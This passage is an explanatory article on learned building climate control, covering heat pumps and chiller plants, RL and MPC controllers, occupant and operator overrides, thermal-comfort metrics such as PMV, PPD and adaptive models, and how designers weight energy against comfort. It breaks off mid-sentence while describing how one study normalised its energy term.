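# Objectives and occupant overrides in learned building climate control

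## How a building is heated and cooled, and where a learned controller fits

Building climate control is the automatic regulation of indoor temperature, humidity and fresh air. The equipment is called HVAC, for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. It ranges from a single heat pump with a thermostat to a set of chillers serving an entire hospital. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) puts HVAC's share of global greenhouse gas emissions at about 15% and its energy bill at roughly $1 trillion a year.

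Fixed rules control nearly all of this equipment. Researchers have also tried two kinds of software that compute actions themselves: reinforcement learning (RL), which learns what to do from experience, and model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead using a model of the building. Both remain uncommon outside research. Khabbazi and colleagues counted 2,892 papers on the two methods, of which only 4% described tests in real buildings, and they call industry adoption slow.

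Whatever the method, an engineer has to specify what the controller should achieve. This objective is usually a formula that combines energy use, indoor temperature and some limits on the equipment. The formula approximates what people want, which is to be comfortable without paying much and to have equipment that lasts, but it can fail to capture this. People in the building can also overrule the controller by turning a dial or switching it off, and then it matters how the controller treats the interruption. Both problems depend on how heat moves through a building and which decisions a learned controller makes.

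### Heat into a house

A heat pump moves heat instead of making it. In winter, a fluid called a refrigerant evaporates inside an outdoor coil and absorbs heat from the outside air, even when that air is cold. A compressor raises the pressure of the vapour, which then condenses in an indoor coil and releases the heat. A fan blows house air across that coil and into the ducts. In summer, a reversing valve sends the refrigerant the other way. Because the electricity only drives the transfer, a well-installed unit can deliver two to four times as much heat as the electrical energy it consumes, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Air-Source Heat Pumps*. Engineers call that ratio the coefficient of performance.

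Cold weather limits a heat pump's advantage. A house loses heat faster as the outdoor temperature drops, and at a temperature called the balance point, the loss equals the most heat the pump can deliver. Below it, electric resistance elements ("strip heat") make up the difference, producing one unit of heat per unit of electricity. A controller that lets a house cool overnight and then demands a quick recovery at dawn can lose part of its savings by triggering strip heat. A bigger heat pump would lower the balance point, but it costs more to buy and typically runs less efficiently. Oversized heating is already common. In *Data-driven estimation of design heating loads for HVAC equipment sizing*, Lee, Pergantis and Kircher (2026) found that existing heaters in 74 American houses averaged 2.75 times the size that thermostat data implied.

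### Heat out of a large building

Sunlight, people, lights and computers all add heat to a large building, and much of the climate-control equipment exists to remove it. The example in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) is a four-storey teaching building in Burnaby, Canada, with ten air-handling units. One of these units serves seven zones, made up of six classrooms and an office area. A zone is any part of a building that a single controller can control. Fans draw air back from the zones. Dampers let some of it out and mix the rest with outdoor air, and the mixture passes through a filter and over coils carrying hot or cold water. At each zone, a variable-air-volume unit, essentially a box with a damper, sets how much of the conditioned air enters.

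Water absorbs the classroom's heat in the cold coil, and pumps return it to a chiller. The chiller is a large refrigeration machine that works on the same principle as the heat pump. It moves the heat into a separate loop of "condenser" water, which runs to an outdoor cooling tower, where evaporation releases the heat to the atmosphere. On cold days some plants can cool the water without running the chiller's compressor.

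Luo, Paduraru and colleagues ran a learned controller on two such plants (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). They describe a trade-off between the cooling tower and the chiller. Running the tower harder uses more power but gives colder condenser water, so the chiller uses less. The best way to divide the work between them depends on the weather, the cooling load and the number of machines running, and the fixed rules at these plants handled the trade-off only coarsely.

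### Setpoints, deadbands and thermal mass

A setpoint is the value that a lower-level controller tries to hold, such as 20°C in a bedroom or 7°C for the water leaving a chiller. A thermostat that both heats and cools has two setpoints, and the gap between them is the deadband. Without it, a building could alternate between heating and cooling all afternoon. Under the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 51-11C-40341*, part of the state's energy code, the two setpoints must be at least 5°F (2.8°C) apart, and while the temperature is between them, the equipment must stop heating and cooling the zone or do as little of either as it can. ASHRAE (2024), the engineering society that publishes the main American energy standard for commercial buildings, notes that the standard has required a deadband since 1989 but sets no minimum for the deadband users later choose, which is often below 5°F.

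How fast a room drifts across its deadband depends on its thermal mass, meaning the capacity of the air, walls, floors and furniture to store heat. The simplest useful description treats the whole room as one lump at a single temperature T:

C dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + Q

C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the lump by one degree. R is the thermal resistance of the walls, windows and leaks, the temperature difference in degrees needed to drive one kilowatt through them. T_out is the outdoor temperature, and Q is all the heat arriving inside from the plant, sun, people and appliances. If the temperature is steady, the left side is zero and Q must equal the heat loss, (T − T_out)/R.

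Now switch the heating off and ignore the sun and the people, so that Q = 0. The equation then has an exact solution:

T(t) = T_out + (T_start − T_out) × e^(−t/RC)

The product RC is the time constant, measured in hours. Halloran, Lizana and McCulloch (2024), in *Quantifying national space heating flexibility potential at high spatial resolution*, estimated these quantities for British homes in each region from gas consumption. The median values were 6.5 kWh per °C for heat capacity, 0.21 kW per °C for heat loss (so R is about 4.8°C per kW) and 30.6 hours for the time constant.

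If such a home is modelled as one room, keeping it at 21°C when it is 5°C outside takes about 3.4 kW of heat. With the heating off, it cools to 20.5°C after one hour, 19.5°C after three hours and 18°C after 6.4 hours. On the coldest winter days in the data, averaging −5.8°C, the fall from 21°C to 18°C takes 3.6 hours.

These numbers are less certain than they look. Energy performance certificates gave an estimated median time constant of 22.8 hours. Temperature records from a heat pump trial gave 44.4 hours, but the homes in that trial were larger and better insulated than average. A controller that plans with the wrong value will start heating too early or too late.

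The single lump is also a simplification, since air cools faster than masonry. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) modelled an occupied 1920s house in Indiana and added a second heat flow, between the air and a deep mass that stays at a constant temperature. With the values they fitted for their MPC controller, the mass returns about 2.5 kW to the air once the air has fallen to 18°C. The model would be inaccurate over a long shutdown because its deep mass never cools, but they judged it good enough for a house with forced-air heating.

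### The layers of control

Device-level loops control the machinery directly, without using forecasts. Each one compares a measurement with its setpoint and adjusts a machine to reduce the difference, for example by opening a hot-water valve further while the supply air is too cold, or slowing a compressor as the room nears its target. Most use proportional-integral (PI) control, which bases the correction on the current error and the error accumulated over time, or PID control, which adds a derivative term.

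Above them, a set of programmed rules, called the sequence of operations, determines which machines run and what setpoints the loops receive. Contractors used to write a new sequence for each building, and many still do. ASHRAE's *Guideline 36-2021* (2021) offers standard sequences because custom ones "are often dumbed down" and waste energy. According to ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency research group, the guideline includes separate modes for occupied hours, morning warm-up and night setback, and supply-air temperatures that change with the zones' demand for cooling. It also includes "trim and respond" control of duct pressure, which gradually lowers the setpoint until enough zones signal a shortage of air, then steps it back up.

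Most learned controllers are supervisory, meaning they choose setpoints and schedules that the existing device-level loops carry out. Khabbazi and colleagues classed 39 of 52 residential field tests and 109 of 154 commercial ones as supervisory. In the rest, the controller drove dampers, valves or compressors directly. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that RL can also tune the gains of an existing PID loop, replace the loop, or work in combination with MPC.

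A controller that works through a thermostat can influence power use only indirectly, even if its objective penalizes power use. The controllers in the Indiana house planned heat pump power in kilowatts, but the thermostat accepted only temperatures, in half-degree steps. Mulayim and colleagues therefore sent it the temperature planned for the next hour, rounded, and relied on the manufacturer's control loop to follow it. The heat pump sometimes drew a very different amount of power from what the controller had planned.

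One benefit in the plants that Luo and colleagues controlled was that the building management system (the computer that runs the sequence of operations) checked every action from the learned controller and could alter it before equipment received it.

### The same room under RL and MPC

On a 5°C night, the occupants of the British home described earlier might accept 18°C overnight and want 20°C at 6 a.m. If their heat pump can deliver 6 kW, the heat balance implies that warming the home from 18°C to 20°C takes a little over four hours, so the heating has to start shortly before 2 a.m. The two methods determine this start time in different ways, without a programmer specifying it.

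In RL, the state is what the controller can measure, here the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the hour. The action is the setpoint for the next hour. After each hour the controller receives a reward, a single number: minus the cost of the electricity, minus a penalty if the room is colder than people want. (How to measure discomfort and how heavily to weigh it are large questions of their own.) A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and RL searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

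G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Heating at 2 a.m. costs money immediately but avoids a penalty for a cold room at 6 a.m., four steps later. With γ = 0.5, that penalty counts for a sixteenth of its full size, so the best-scoring policy may well leave the room cold at breakfast. With γ = 0.99, the penalty keeps 96% of its weight.

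Q-learning, a common form of RL, stores an estimate of the return from taking each action in each state. After every hour, it moves the estimate for the action just taken toward the reward received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Over many nights, these updates carry the 6 a.m. penalty back to the estimates for earlier hours, until heating at 2 a.m. has a higher estimated return than waiting.

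The learner has to try poor actions to find out that they are poor, and it gains experience slowly in a real building. Luo and colleagues' controller made one decision every five minutes, which yielded around 300 samples a day. Khabbazi and colleagues report that the usual remedy is to train the controller in a simulator before using it in the building. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so their controller learned from plant records and live operation, with 5% of its decisions used for exploration.

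MPC starts with a model of the heat balance. At midnight it takes the measured temperature and a weather forecast, and uses the model to predict what any heating plan would do over the next 24 hours, called the horizon. It then solves for the plan with the lowest total cost that respects limits such as the heat pump's maximum power. The cost can be the RL reward with its sign reversed. The controller carries out only the first hour of the plan. At 1 a.m. it measures the temperature again, shifts the horizon forward an hour and solves the problem again, so if the room has cooled faster than predicted, the heating starts earlier. MPC takes engineering work because somebody has to build the model and arrange the forecasts, but the models are often simple. Two-thirds of the MPC field papers in the review by Khabbazi and colleagues used linear models, most of them thermal circuits of the kind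 above.

### Where the two methods run together

Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary between MPC and model-based RL "blurry", and their experiment shows why. Both of their controllers used the same thermal circuit, hourly step and 24-hour horizon, and both solved an optimisation problem and applied only the first action. For MPC, the engineers fitted the model once, before deployment. The RL controller, Ibex-RL, got its starting values by imitating records of the existing controls. It then updated its model from each day's data, along with the weights in its internal cost, to increase a reward with the same form as the MPC cost. Adaptive versions of MPC also revise their models during operation, so updating does not separate the two families.

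A fitted model may not describe the building accurately. Before deployment, the two methods estimated the same house's thermal resistance to the outdoors at 2.04 and 1.07°C per kW. Ibex-RL's estimate of the area through which sunlight warms the house later drifted below zero, which would mean that sunlight cooled the house. The controller still heated the house in a broadly sensible way.

Luo and colleagues built an RL controller that is close to MPC with a very short horizon, though it contains no physical model. Neural networks predict energy use and sensor readings over the next 15 minutes for up to 100,000 candidate actions. The software discards actions likely to break a limit and usually takes the one with the best predicted energy score. When judging whether a controller pursues the right thing, knowing who wrote its objective and whether the software can change its own weights after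 installation is more useful than knowing whether it is called RL or MPC.

### Three kinds of override

An override is a person's action that replaces the automatic controller's choice, temporarily or permanently. What the action means depends greatly on who takes it.

An occupant who adjusts the thermostat changes the target for one home or zone, and the controller normally keeps running with the new target. Smart thermostats log these changes, and Lee and colleagues describe one manufacturer's data-donation programme whose records include temperature settings and overrides. How much energy an override uses can depend on the heating system's wiring, which neither the occupant nor the supervisory controller determines. The U.S. Department of Energy warns that many heat pumps have controls wired wrongly, so that raising the thermostat by more than 3°F turns on the strip heat whatever the weather.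 With such wiring, someone who raises the setting from 66°F to 70°F on a 50°F day pays for resistance heating when the compressor could have supplied the heat.

A facility operator can take back control of the whole plant. At Luo and colleagues' sites, the learned controller could only send recommendations until an operator flipped a switch to accept them. The research team and Trane, the company that supplied the building management system, could each disable the controller whenever its recommendations made them uneasy, and Trane then had to flip the switch by hand before the controller could resume. The plant also had a fallback, which is not an override because no person acts. It reverted to its old rules automatically if the controller broke a constraint by too much or found no permissible action.

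In demand response, a utility changes electricity use when the grid is strained, for instance by raising the thermostat setpoints of enrolled homes on a hot afternoon. A household that opts out and restores its own setting is refusing the utility's request, and it may have had no complaint about how its thermostat behaved the day before. An occupant may therefore change the setpoint because the room is too warm or because the utility's terms are unwelcome that day, and a log of setpoint changes alone may not show which.

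## Turning thermal comfort into a number

The heating example in the previous section penalized the controller whenever the room was colder than people wanted. The penalty formula can use only what the sensors measure, and any feeling it does not capture has no effect on the controller's actions. The formulas in use range from a single subtraction to a statistical model of one person's comfort votes.

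### Targets, bands and Kelvin-hours

The simplest formula is the distance between the room temperature T and a target T*:

c = |T − T*|

Penalizing deviation from a target temperature requires only one thermometer. The target usually comes from convention, and Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give 20°C in winter and 24°C in summer as the customary fixed values. But the penalty applies to every tenth of a degree, so the heating and cooling equipment works to prevent even drifts too small for anyone to notice.

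A comfort band removes the charge within a range. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, used a band of 20–26°C for two RL controllers in a simulation of an eight-zone residential site in Morocco. Their penalty for each zone is linear outside the band:

c(T) = 20 − T if T is below 20°C
c(T) = 0 if T is between 20°C and 26°C
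c(T) = T − 26 if T is above 26°C

This still needs only one thermometer per zone. It leaves out humidity, air movement, sunlight, clothing and activity, and it scores 20°C and 26°C as equally good.

To turn a momentary penalty into a total, the designer multiplies each violation by how long it lasts and adds up the results:

D = Σ c(T) × Δt

The unit of discomfort is the Kelvin-hour (K h), which is one degree outside the comfort band for one hour. If the heating in the British home from the previous section starts at 6 a.m. instead of shortly before 2 a.m., the room starts at 18°C and doesn't reach the desired 20°C until about 10:15, which adds up to about 4 K h. Being half a degree too cold for eight hours also adds up to 4 K h, and so does a single hour at 16°C, though most people would mind that hour much more. Squaring the number of degrees before adding up the hours distinguishes these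 two cases, giving 2 for the eight hours and 16 for the single hour.

Many papers also report a violation rate, the share of time spent outside the band. Ziadi and colleagues count a time step as a violation if any of the eight zones is outside 20–26°C. Their two learned controllers had violation rates of 15.4% and 37.8%, compared with 46.6% for fixed rules. Violation rates don't measure how far a temperature is outside the band, so a zone at 19.9°C counts the same as one at 12°C.

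### PMV and PPD

At the same air temperature, a person in a T-shirt by a cold window will feel colder than a person in a jumper who has just climbed the stairs. Predicted Mean Vote (PMV) is meant to account for such differences. It estimates the average vote of a large group on a seven-point scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). According to *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019), P. O. Fanger developed it from climate-chamber tests on 1,396 people, most of them of college age.

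PMV has six inputs. Four describe the room: air temperature, mean radiant temperature (the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces, as the body exchanges radiation with them), air speed and humidity. The other two describe the people, namely their metabolic rate and the insulation of their clothes. ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2005), the international standard for the method, measures metabolic rate in met (1 met = 58.2 watts per square metre of body surface) and clothing in clo (1 clo = 0.155 m²K/W). The formula is

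PMV = (0.303 e^(−0.036M) + 0.028) × L

where M is the metabolic rate in W/m² and L is the thermal load, the heat the body produces minus the heat it loses. The standard subtracts these losses, with W for mechanical work, p_a for water vapour pressure, t_a for air temperature, t_r for mean radiant temperature, t_cl for the temperature of the clothing surface, f_cl for the extra surface area that clothes add and h_c for the convection coefficient:

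- moisture diffusing through the skin: 0.00305 × [5733 − 6.99(M − W) − p_a]
- sweat: 0.42 × [(M − W) − 58.15]
- breathing: 0.000017 M (5867 − p_a) + 0.0014 M (34 − t_a)
- radiation: 3.96 × 10⁻⁸ f_cl [(t_cl + 273)⁴ − (t_r + 273)⁴]
- convection: f_cl h_c (t_cl − t_a)

Clothing enters through t_cl, which a computer finds by iteration.

Few buildings can supply all six inputs. Radiant temperature and air speed are hard to measure, as *Development of Low-Cost IoT Units for Thermal Comfort Measurement* (2024) notes, and no ordinary sensor can detect what a person is wearing. Kang, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal monitoring of twenty homes reveals spatiotemporal dynamics*, had about half a dozen temperature sensors in each house and still had to assume most of the other inputs. They set radiant temperature equal to air temperature, fixed the air speed, and assigned every occupant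 0.51 clo and 1.1 met from April to September. *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025) instead uses software to estimate clothing and activity from camera images twice a second, though many occupants would presumably object to the camera.

PMV also assumes steady conditions. ISO allows minor fluctuations if the user averages the inputs over the previous hour, but a controller that preheats at dawn or lets the temperature drift through the afternoon deliberately makes conditions less steady. ISO also restricts the index to values between −2 and +2. PMV doesn't cover local discomfort either. According to a separate formula in the same standard, air that is 5°C warmer at head height than at the ankles bothers about 19% of seated people, even if PMV is zero.

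Predicted Percentage of Dissatisfied (PPD) converts the average vote into a share of unhappy people. ISO counts as dissatisfied anyone who would vote cool, cold, warm or hot:

PPD = 100 − 95 × e^(−0.03353 PMV⁴ − 0.2179 PMV²)

At PMV = 0 the exponential equals 1 and PPD is at its minimum of 5%. Individual votes scatter around the mean, so even the best single set of conditions leaves about one person in twenty dissatisfied. The curve is flat near the middle and steep further out. PPD is 6% at a PMV of ±0.2, 10% at ±0.5, 26% at ±1 and 77% at ±2. A controller that minimises PPD therefore gains little by moving PMV from 0.2 to 0, and it cannot help the last 5%, who would need a different room or their own fan.

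Designers often turn PMV back into a band, and the band's width affects how many violations they count. *ThermoLLM* (2026), which describes a controller built on a large language model, counts a violation whenever PMV leaves the range ±0.5. It compares its results with those of an earlier study that used ±0.7, which corresponds to about 15% dissatisfied. The earlier study got lower violation rates partly because its band was wider.

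The current edition of the standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), keeps PMV and PPD and corrects the calculation program. It drops the 2005 text on long-term evaluation, adaptation and diversity. A controller designer needs long-term evaluation to add up discomfort over a season.

### The same room in different clothes

Take an office at 22°C, with walls at the same temperature, 60% relative humidity and almost still air (0.1 m/s). The ISO equations give these results for four guesses about the people in it:

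| Clothing | Activity | PMV | PPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer clothes (0.5 clo) | Desk work (1.2 met) | −0.75 | 17% |
| Winter indoor clothes (1.0 clo) | Desk work (1.2 met) | +0.16 | 5.5% |
| Summer clothes (0.5 clo) | Light activity on foot (1.6 met) | +0.05 | 5% |
| Summer clothes (0.5 clo) | Sitting at rest (1.0 met) | −1.45 | 48% |

With summer clothes and desk work, the room fails both the ±0.5 and the ±0.7 test. Changing only the clothing, or only the activity, makes it pass easily. These guessed values also change the temperature the controller should aim for. For desk work, the neutral point is about 24.5°C at 0.5 clo and about 21.3°C at 1.0 clo, a difference of roughly 3°C that depends entirely on a manually entered constant. If the constant is wrong, the controller can hold its computed PMV at zero all day in a room where most people are uncomfortable.

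### How PMV compares with real votes

Cheung and colleagues compared PMV with 56,771 votes from the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, a collection of field studies from around the world in which people voted on how they felt while researchers measured the room. PMV matched the vote on the seven-point scale 34% of the time, and its average error was one point. Accuracy was about the same with and without air conditioning and lowest in homes, at 25%. Predictions of "cold" were right 7% of the time and predictions of "cool" 11%, both below the 14% expected from random guessing.

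Individual differences don't fully explain PMV's errors. No average predicts individuals well, but PMV also mispredicts the average vote of a group, which Fanger designed it to predict. Cheung and colleagues averaged all the votes cast in conditions with similar PMV and found that the average vote rose by only 0.41 points for each point of PMV. When the model predicted that a group would be cold, the group's average vote was barely "slightly cool".

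PMV's errors in both directions matter for a controller. Around PMV = 0, where PPD predicts 5% dissatisfied, about 25% of votes called the conditions unacceptable. In conditions that PMV classed as cool or cold, close to 75% of votes called them acceptable. The comparison with PPD is rough because asking whether conditions are unacceptable is slightly different from asking whether people are dissatisfied. A controller with an objective based on PMV would use energy to avoid conditions that most people accept, but make no change in a room where a quarter of them object. The PPD curve held up fairly well near the middle of the scale when the researchers calculated it from people's actual sensations, which suggests that PMV was the main source of the error. ASHRAE had already removed PPD from its comfort standard in 2017.

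Later tests also found that PMV often mispredicts how people feel. *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models* used 41,977 Chinese records and found 41.2% accuracy in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9% in buildings running without heating or cooling. Accuracy did not exceed 60% in any subset. In the American homes that Kang and colleagues monitored, the average error was nearly zero when temperatures were steady, but individual errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Only one point separates "neutral" from "slightly cool", so the predictions are too imprecise to show whether a given person wants more heat.

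### Women and cold offices

PMV tends to predict that women feel warmer than they do. Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt (2015), in *Energy consumption in buildings and female thermal demand*, argued that the standard metabolic rates describe an average man and may overestimate women's by up to 35%. CIBSE Journal reports that the Maastricht team put women's average resting rate at 48 W/m². One met is 58.2 W/m², about 21% more. In the office example, if the standard 1.2 met for desk work is 20% too high for a group of women in summer clothes, their true rate is 1.0 met. PMV at 22°C then falls from −0.75 to −1.45, and the predicted share of dissatisfied women rises from 17% to 48%.

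The evidence for the exact correction is thin. *Researchers suggest office thermostat settings biased against women* (2015) reports the researcher van Hoof's point that the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

The evidence that women are colder in offices is much stronger. Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues (2021), in *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort*, analysed 38,851 survey responses from 435 American office buildings. They found 38% of respondents dissatisfied with the temperature, against the 20% that comfort standards allow. The odds of dissatisfaction were 1.8 times as high for women as for men, and dissatisfied women were over three times as likely as dissatisfied men to feel too cold in summer. Buildings and respondents chose to take part, so the 38% may not represent all American offices. The team therefore also collected 16,791 Twitter posts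 about cold offices. About two-thirds came from women, and women's complaints rose in summer.

Parkinson and colleagues disagree with the usual explanation. They argue that citing women's lower metabolic rates and lighter clothes makes women the source of the problem, when the offices are too cold because operators set thermostats below the recommended range and badly configured equipment supplies too much cold air. The two explanations call for different changes to a learned controller. A better constant will help if the metabolic rate in PMV is wrong, but if the building has been too cold for years, a controller that takes its target or band from the old setpoints will keep overcooling regardless of its comfort model.

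### Limits that follow the weather

Adaptive comfort models start from a different observation, that people who have just lived through a warm week accept a warmer room. They estimate a neutral indoor temperature directly from recent outdoor temperatures. The version that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues quote is

T_n = 0.31 T_rm + 17.8

where T_rm is a running mean of the outdoor temperature in °C. After a spell averaging 10°C, the neutral temperature is 20.9°C. After a spell averaging 25°C, it is about 25.5°C, which is 1.5°C above the fixed summer setpoint. The ASHRAE standard puts the limits that 80% of people should accept 3.5°C on either side.

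The adaptive comfort model needs only an indoor thermometer and a weather feed. Its formula omits clothing and activity because the fitted relationship between outdoor temperature and comfort already includes their effects, since people dress for the season. The model is meant for naturally ventilated buildings, where occupants can open a window, and is of little use for a sealed office with a dress code.

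Kang and colleagues tested these limits in 19 of their 20 homes, asking occupants through a phone app how satisfied they were. The 80% limits contained 1,071 of the 1,300 satisfied votes (82%) and 151 of the 192 dissatisfied votes (79%), so they hardly distinguished comfort from discomfort. An objective that penalised only departures from this band would have penalised the controller for 41 of the dissatisfied votes and 229 of the satisfied ones. All the homes had central air conditioning, which puts them outside the model's intended use, but smart thermostats operate in homes like these.

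### Models of one person

A personal comfort model is a classifier fitted to one person's votes, usually "cooler", "no change" or "warmer", so that it predicts that person's vote from sensor readings instead of relying on a group average. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (Ihianle, Manu and colleagues, 2026) uses heart rate, skin temperature at the wrist and ankle, the temperature close to the body, and outdoor weather. Its models output a probability for each of the three votes, and RL controllers were rewarded for raising predicted comfort and penalized for unnecessary or unstable actions. The dataset contained no indoor temperatures or thermostat settings, so the controllers acted only on a proxy for room conditions. The comfort results are therefore the fitted models' predictions, not reports from occupants who experienced the controllers' actions.

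The main burden of a personal model is the number of votes it needs from each person. Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, cite estimates of 60 to 200, and in their own data they saw no clear point at which more votes stopped helping. They tested personal models on 20 people in Singapore who had voted for six months and on 72 people whose watches prompted them seven times a day for four weeks. Median accuracy was 74% in the first group and 78% in the second, only slightly better than the roughly 70% and 75% achieved by always predicting each person's most common vote.

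Most votes are "no change", which distorts the accuracy figures. One Singapore participant gave 231 votes, of which 225 were "no change". The personal model was 97% accurate for this person but missed all six requests for a change, which are the votes a controller most needs to predict. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also used a score that weights the three answers equally, on which random guessing gets 0.33. Personal models scored 0.51 and 0.41, while PMV scored 0.33 and 0.31. The personal models did best but are still weak on rare votes, partly because people cast so few of them. In the four-week study, people gave the rarest answer about seven times each.

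Quintana and colleagues proposed cohort models, which borrow votes from similar people and need as little as one vote, or only a questionnaire, from a newcomer. A replication by Hirsch and colleagues, including Quintana, found that these models did no better than simple guessing and that information had leaked between training and test data in the original work. Treating a household as the unit may be more promising. In six homes with enough votes to compare, Kang and colleagues found that a person's preferred temperature differed from the overall average by 1.1°F, but from the other occupant's by only 0.65°F.

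### What averages and schedules hide

Each formula so far describes one place at one moment. A controller needs a single score for a whole building over months, and combining the values can lose as much information as using a poor formula. Suppose one room is at 18°C and another at 24°C. Their average is 21°C, which is inside a 20–26°C band, even though the first room is two degrees too cold. Averaging PMV causes the same problem. If half the occupants are at −1 and half at +1, the mean is 0 and the corresponding PPD is 5%, but the average of the two groups' PPD is 26%. For this reason, *ThermoLLM* reports the standard deviation and violation rate of PMV as well as its mean.

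Penalising each zone separately and then summing avoids the cancellation, but one zone can still end up much worse than the rest. In the simulation by Ziadi and colleagues, the controller that saved the most energy (27.6%) left the median zone with 4,513 K h of discomfort over the year and Zone 6 with 10,713 K h. Zone 6 was therefore outside the comfort band by an average of 1.2°C across all hours of the year. It was also the most crowded zone, with 8 of the site's 35 occupants in 16 square metres, and the researchers attribute its discomfort to rapid temperature rises that the controller failed to anticipate. The reward gave Zone 6 one-eighth of the comfort weight, although weighting by number of occupants would have given it almost a quarter.

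Even within a zone, the thermostat may be in the wrong place. In the homes that Kang and colleagues monitored, the largest temperature difference between the thermostat and an occupied room averaged 4.0°F (2.2°C). PMV computed from the occupied rooms matched occupants' votes significantly better than PMV computed at the thermostat. *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* maps PMV values from −1.06 to 0.20 within a single room, which correspond to 29% and 6% of people predicted to be dissatisfied.

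Choosing which hours to count raises a similar problem. *ThermoLLM* counts comfort only in occupied zones, which makes sense because nobody benefits from heating an empty room. But the controller has to know when a room is occupied, and a fixed schedule is often the only source. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a typical configuration with occupied hours from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m., after which the heating setpoint drops from 69.8°F to 60°F (15.6°C). A score that follows this schedule leaves out any discomfort felt by someone still working at 11 p.m. Ziadi and colleagues instead count every hour, but their rule-based controller's setback temperatures, 18°C and 27°C, are outside the comfort band, so reasonable energy savings in empty rooms can count as comfort violations. One alternative is to measure occupancy instead of assuming it. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Building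 Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, train a model to forecast occupancy together with temperature.

ISO advises that humidity has little influence on the comfort number near comfortable temperatures. In the PMV equations, raising relative humidity from 40% to 70% at 26°C adds only about 0.2 to the vote for desk work. Humidity has a larger effect on the cooling plant. Cooling coils remove moisture by chilling air until water condenses, and the need to dehumidify is one likely reason offices in the American South are so cold. Ziadi and colleagues left moisture loads out of their model, so its figures don't include the energy needed to remove the water that people and cooking add to the air.

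The more serious omission is air quality, which neither a temperature band nor PMV measures. In a survey of two Norwegian buildings that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite, occupants rated poor air quality 9 out of 10 for its effect on their comfort and uncomfortable temperature 8. A controller that operates the outdoor-air dampers can save energy in winter by admitting less cold air. Unless the objective or a separate limit covers carbon dioxide or airflow, the controller incurs no penalty for making the room stuffier.

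### The case for a simple band

Many researchers still use a plain temperature band. Ziadi and colleagues give two reasons for doing so. Their site lacks the sensors that PMV would need, and a penalty proportional to the deviation from the band gives the learning algorithm a continuous signal. This linear penalty rewards a controller for warming a room from 15°C to 19°C even if 19°C is still below the band, while a count of violations does not. PMV also varies continuously, so the second reason supports using a linear penalty over a violation count but is a weak argument against using PMV.

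A better argument for using air temperature alone is that a building may lack sensors for most of PMV's other inputs. Cheung and colleagues built a simple model from air temperature alone, and it predicted the votes in their database more accurately than PMV did with all six inputs. Their model had an advantage because they fitted it to that same database. Still, a designer who would have to guess clothing, activity, air speed and radiant temperature has little reason to expect PMV to be more accurate.

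A comfort band applies no penalty between its two limits, so a controller that is also penalized for energy use will tend to settle at whichever limit uses less energy, near 20°C in winter and 26°C in summer. The room then stays near temperatures that the designer may have meant as rare extremes. Only the occupants can show whether these temperatures suit them, through surveys, complaints or thermostat adjustments.

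## Weighing energy against comfort: penalties, constraints and budgets

A controller that minimized only discomfort would hold the comfort band regardless of energy use, while one that minimized only energy would switch the heating off. An objective that includes both needs an exchange rate between them, such as how much electricity is worth using to avoid one kelvin-hour outside the band. Most designers choose that rate themselves and write it into the objective as a weight. Others set a limit on discomfort and use an algorithm to find a rate that keeps discomfort within that limit.

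### The weighted sum

The usual formula for the cost of each time step is

cost = energy + w × discomfort

In RL, the reward is this cost with its sign reversed. If energy is in kWh and discomfort is in K h, then w is in kWh per K h. With w = 1, the controller should use up to 1 kWh to avoid 1 K h of discomfort.

The choice of the weight w can determine whether the controller heats the British home from the first section at all. The home loses 0.21 kW for each degree between indoors and outdoors, so keeping it one degree warmer for an hour takes 0.21 kWh of heat, or 0.07 kWh of electricity if the heat pump's coefficient of performance is 3. At w = 0.1, each degree of warming up to the edge of the band reduces the penalty by more than the electricity it uses, so the controller holds the room at that edge. At w = 0.05, the reduction is smaller than the electricity used, and the controller never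 heats, however cold the house gets. Because the penalty and the energy saved both grow in proportion to the shortfall, the best plan jumps from full comfort to no heating as the weight falls past 0.07.

The jump is less abrupt in real buildings. A heat pump's efficiency changes with the weather, and some of the heat stored in a floor at 5 a.m. leaks out after everyone has left for work, so the break-even price differs from hour to hour.

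Many papers write the weight as a share between 0 and 1. The reward that Ziadi and colleagues used for their eight-zone site was

reward = −ω × λ_E × power − (1 − ω) × λ_T × (sum of the zones' comfort penalties)

The scaling constants λ_E and λ_T convert watts and degrees into numbers of similar size. Doubling λ_T doubles the importance of comfort even if ω stays the same, so ω = 0.5 does not by itself mean that energy and comfort matter equally. Readers need both ω and the constants to know what trade-off a paper used.

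### Why a weight does not carry over

A house that loses heat twice as fast as the British home has a break-even weight of 0.14 kWh per K h, so the weight of 0.1 that kept the British home comfortable would leave this house unheated.

Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, faced this problem on a large scale. They generated 6,000 simulated buildings, from single-family houses to warehouses and medium-sized offices, to test whether RL controllers can adapt to buildings they were not trained on. Energy use depends on the equipment and the type of building, so no single raw weight could express the same trade-off in all of them. Their solution was to normalise the energy term:

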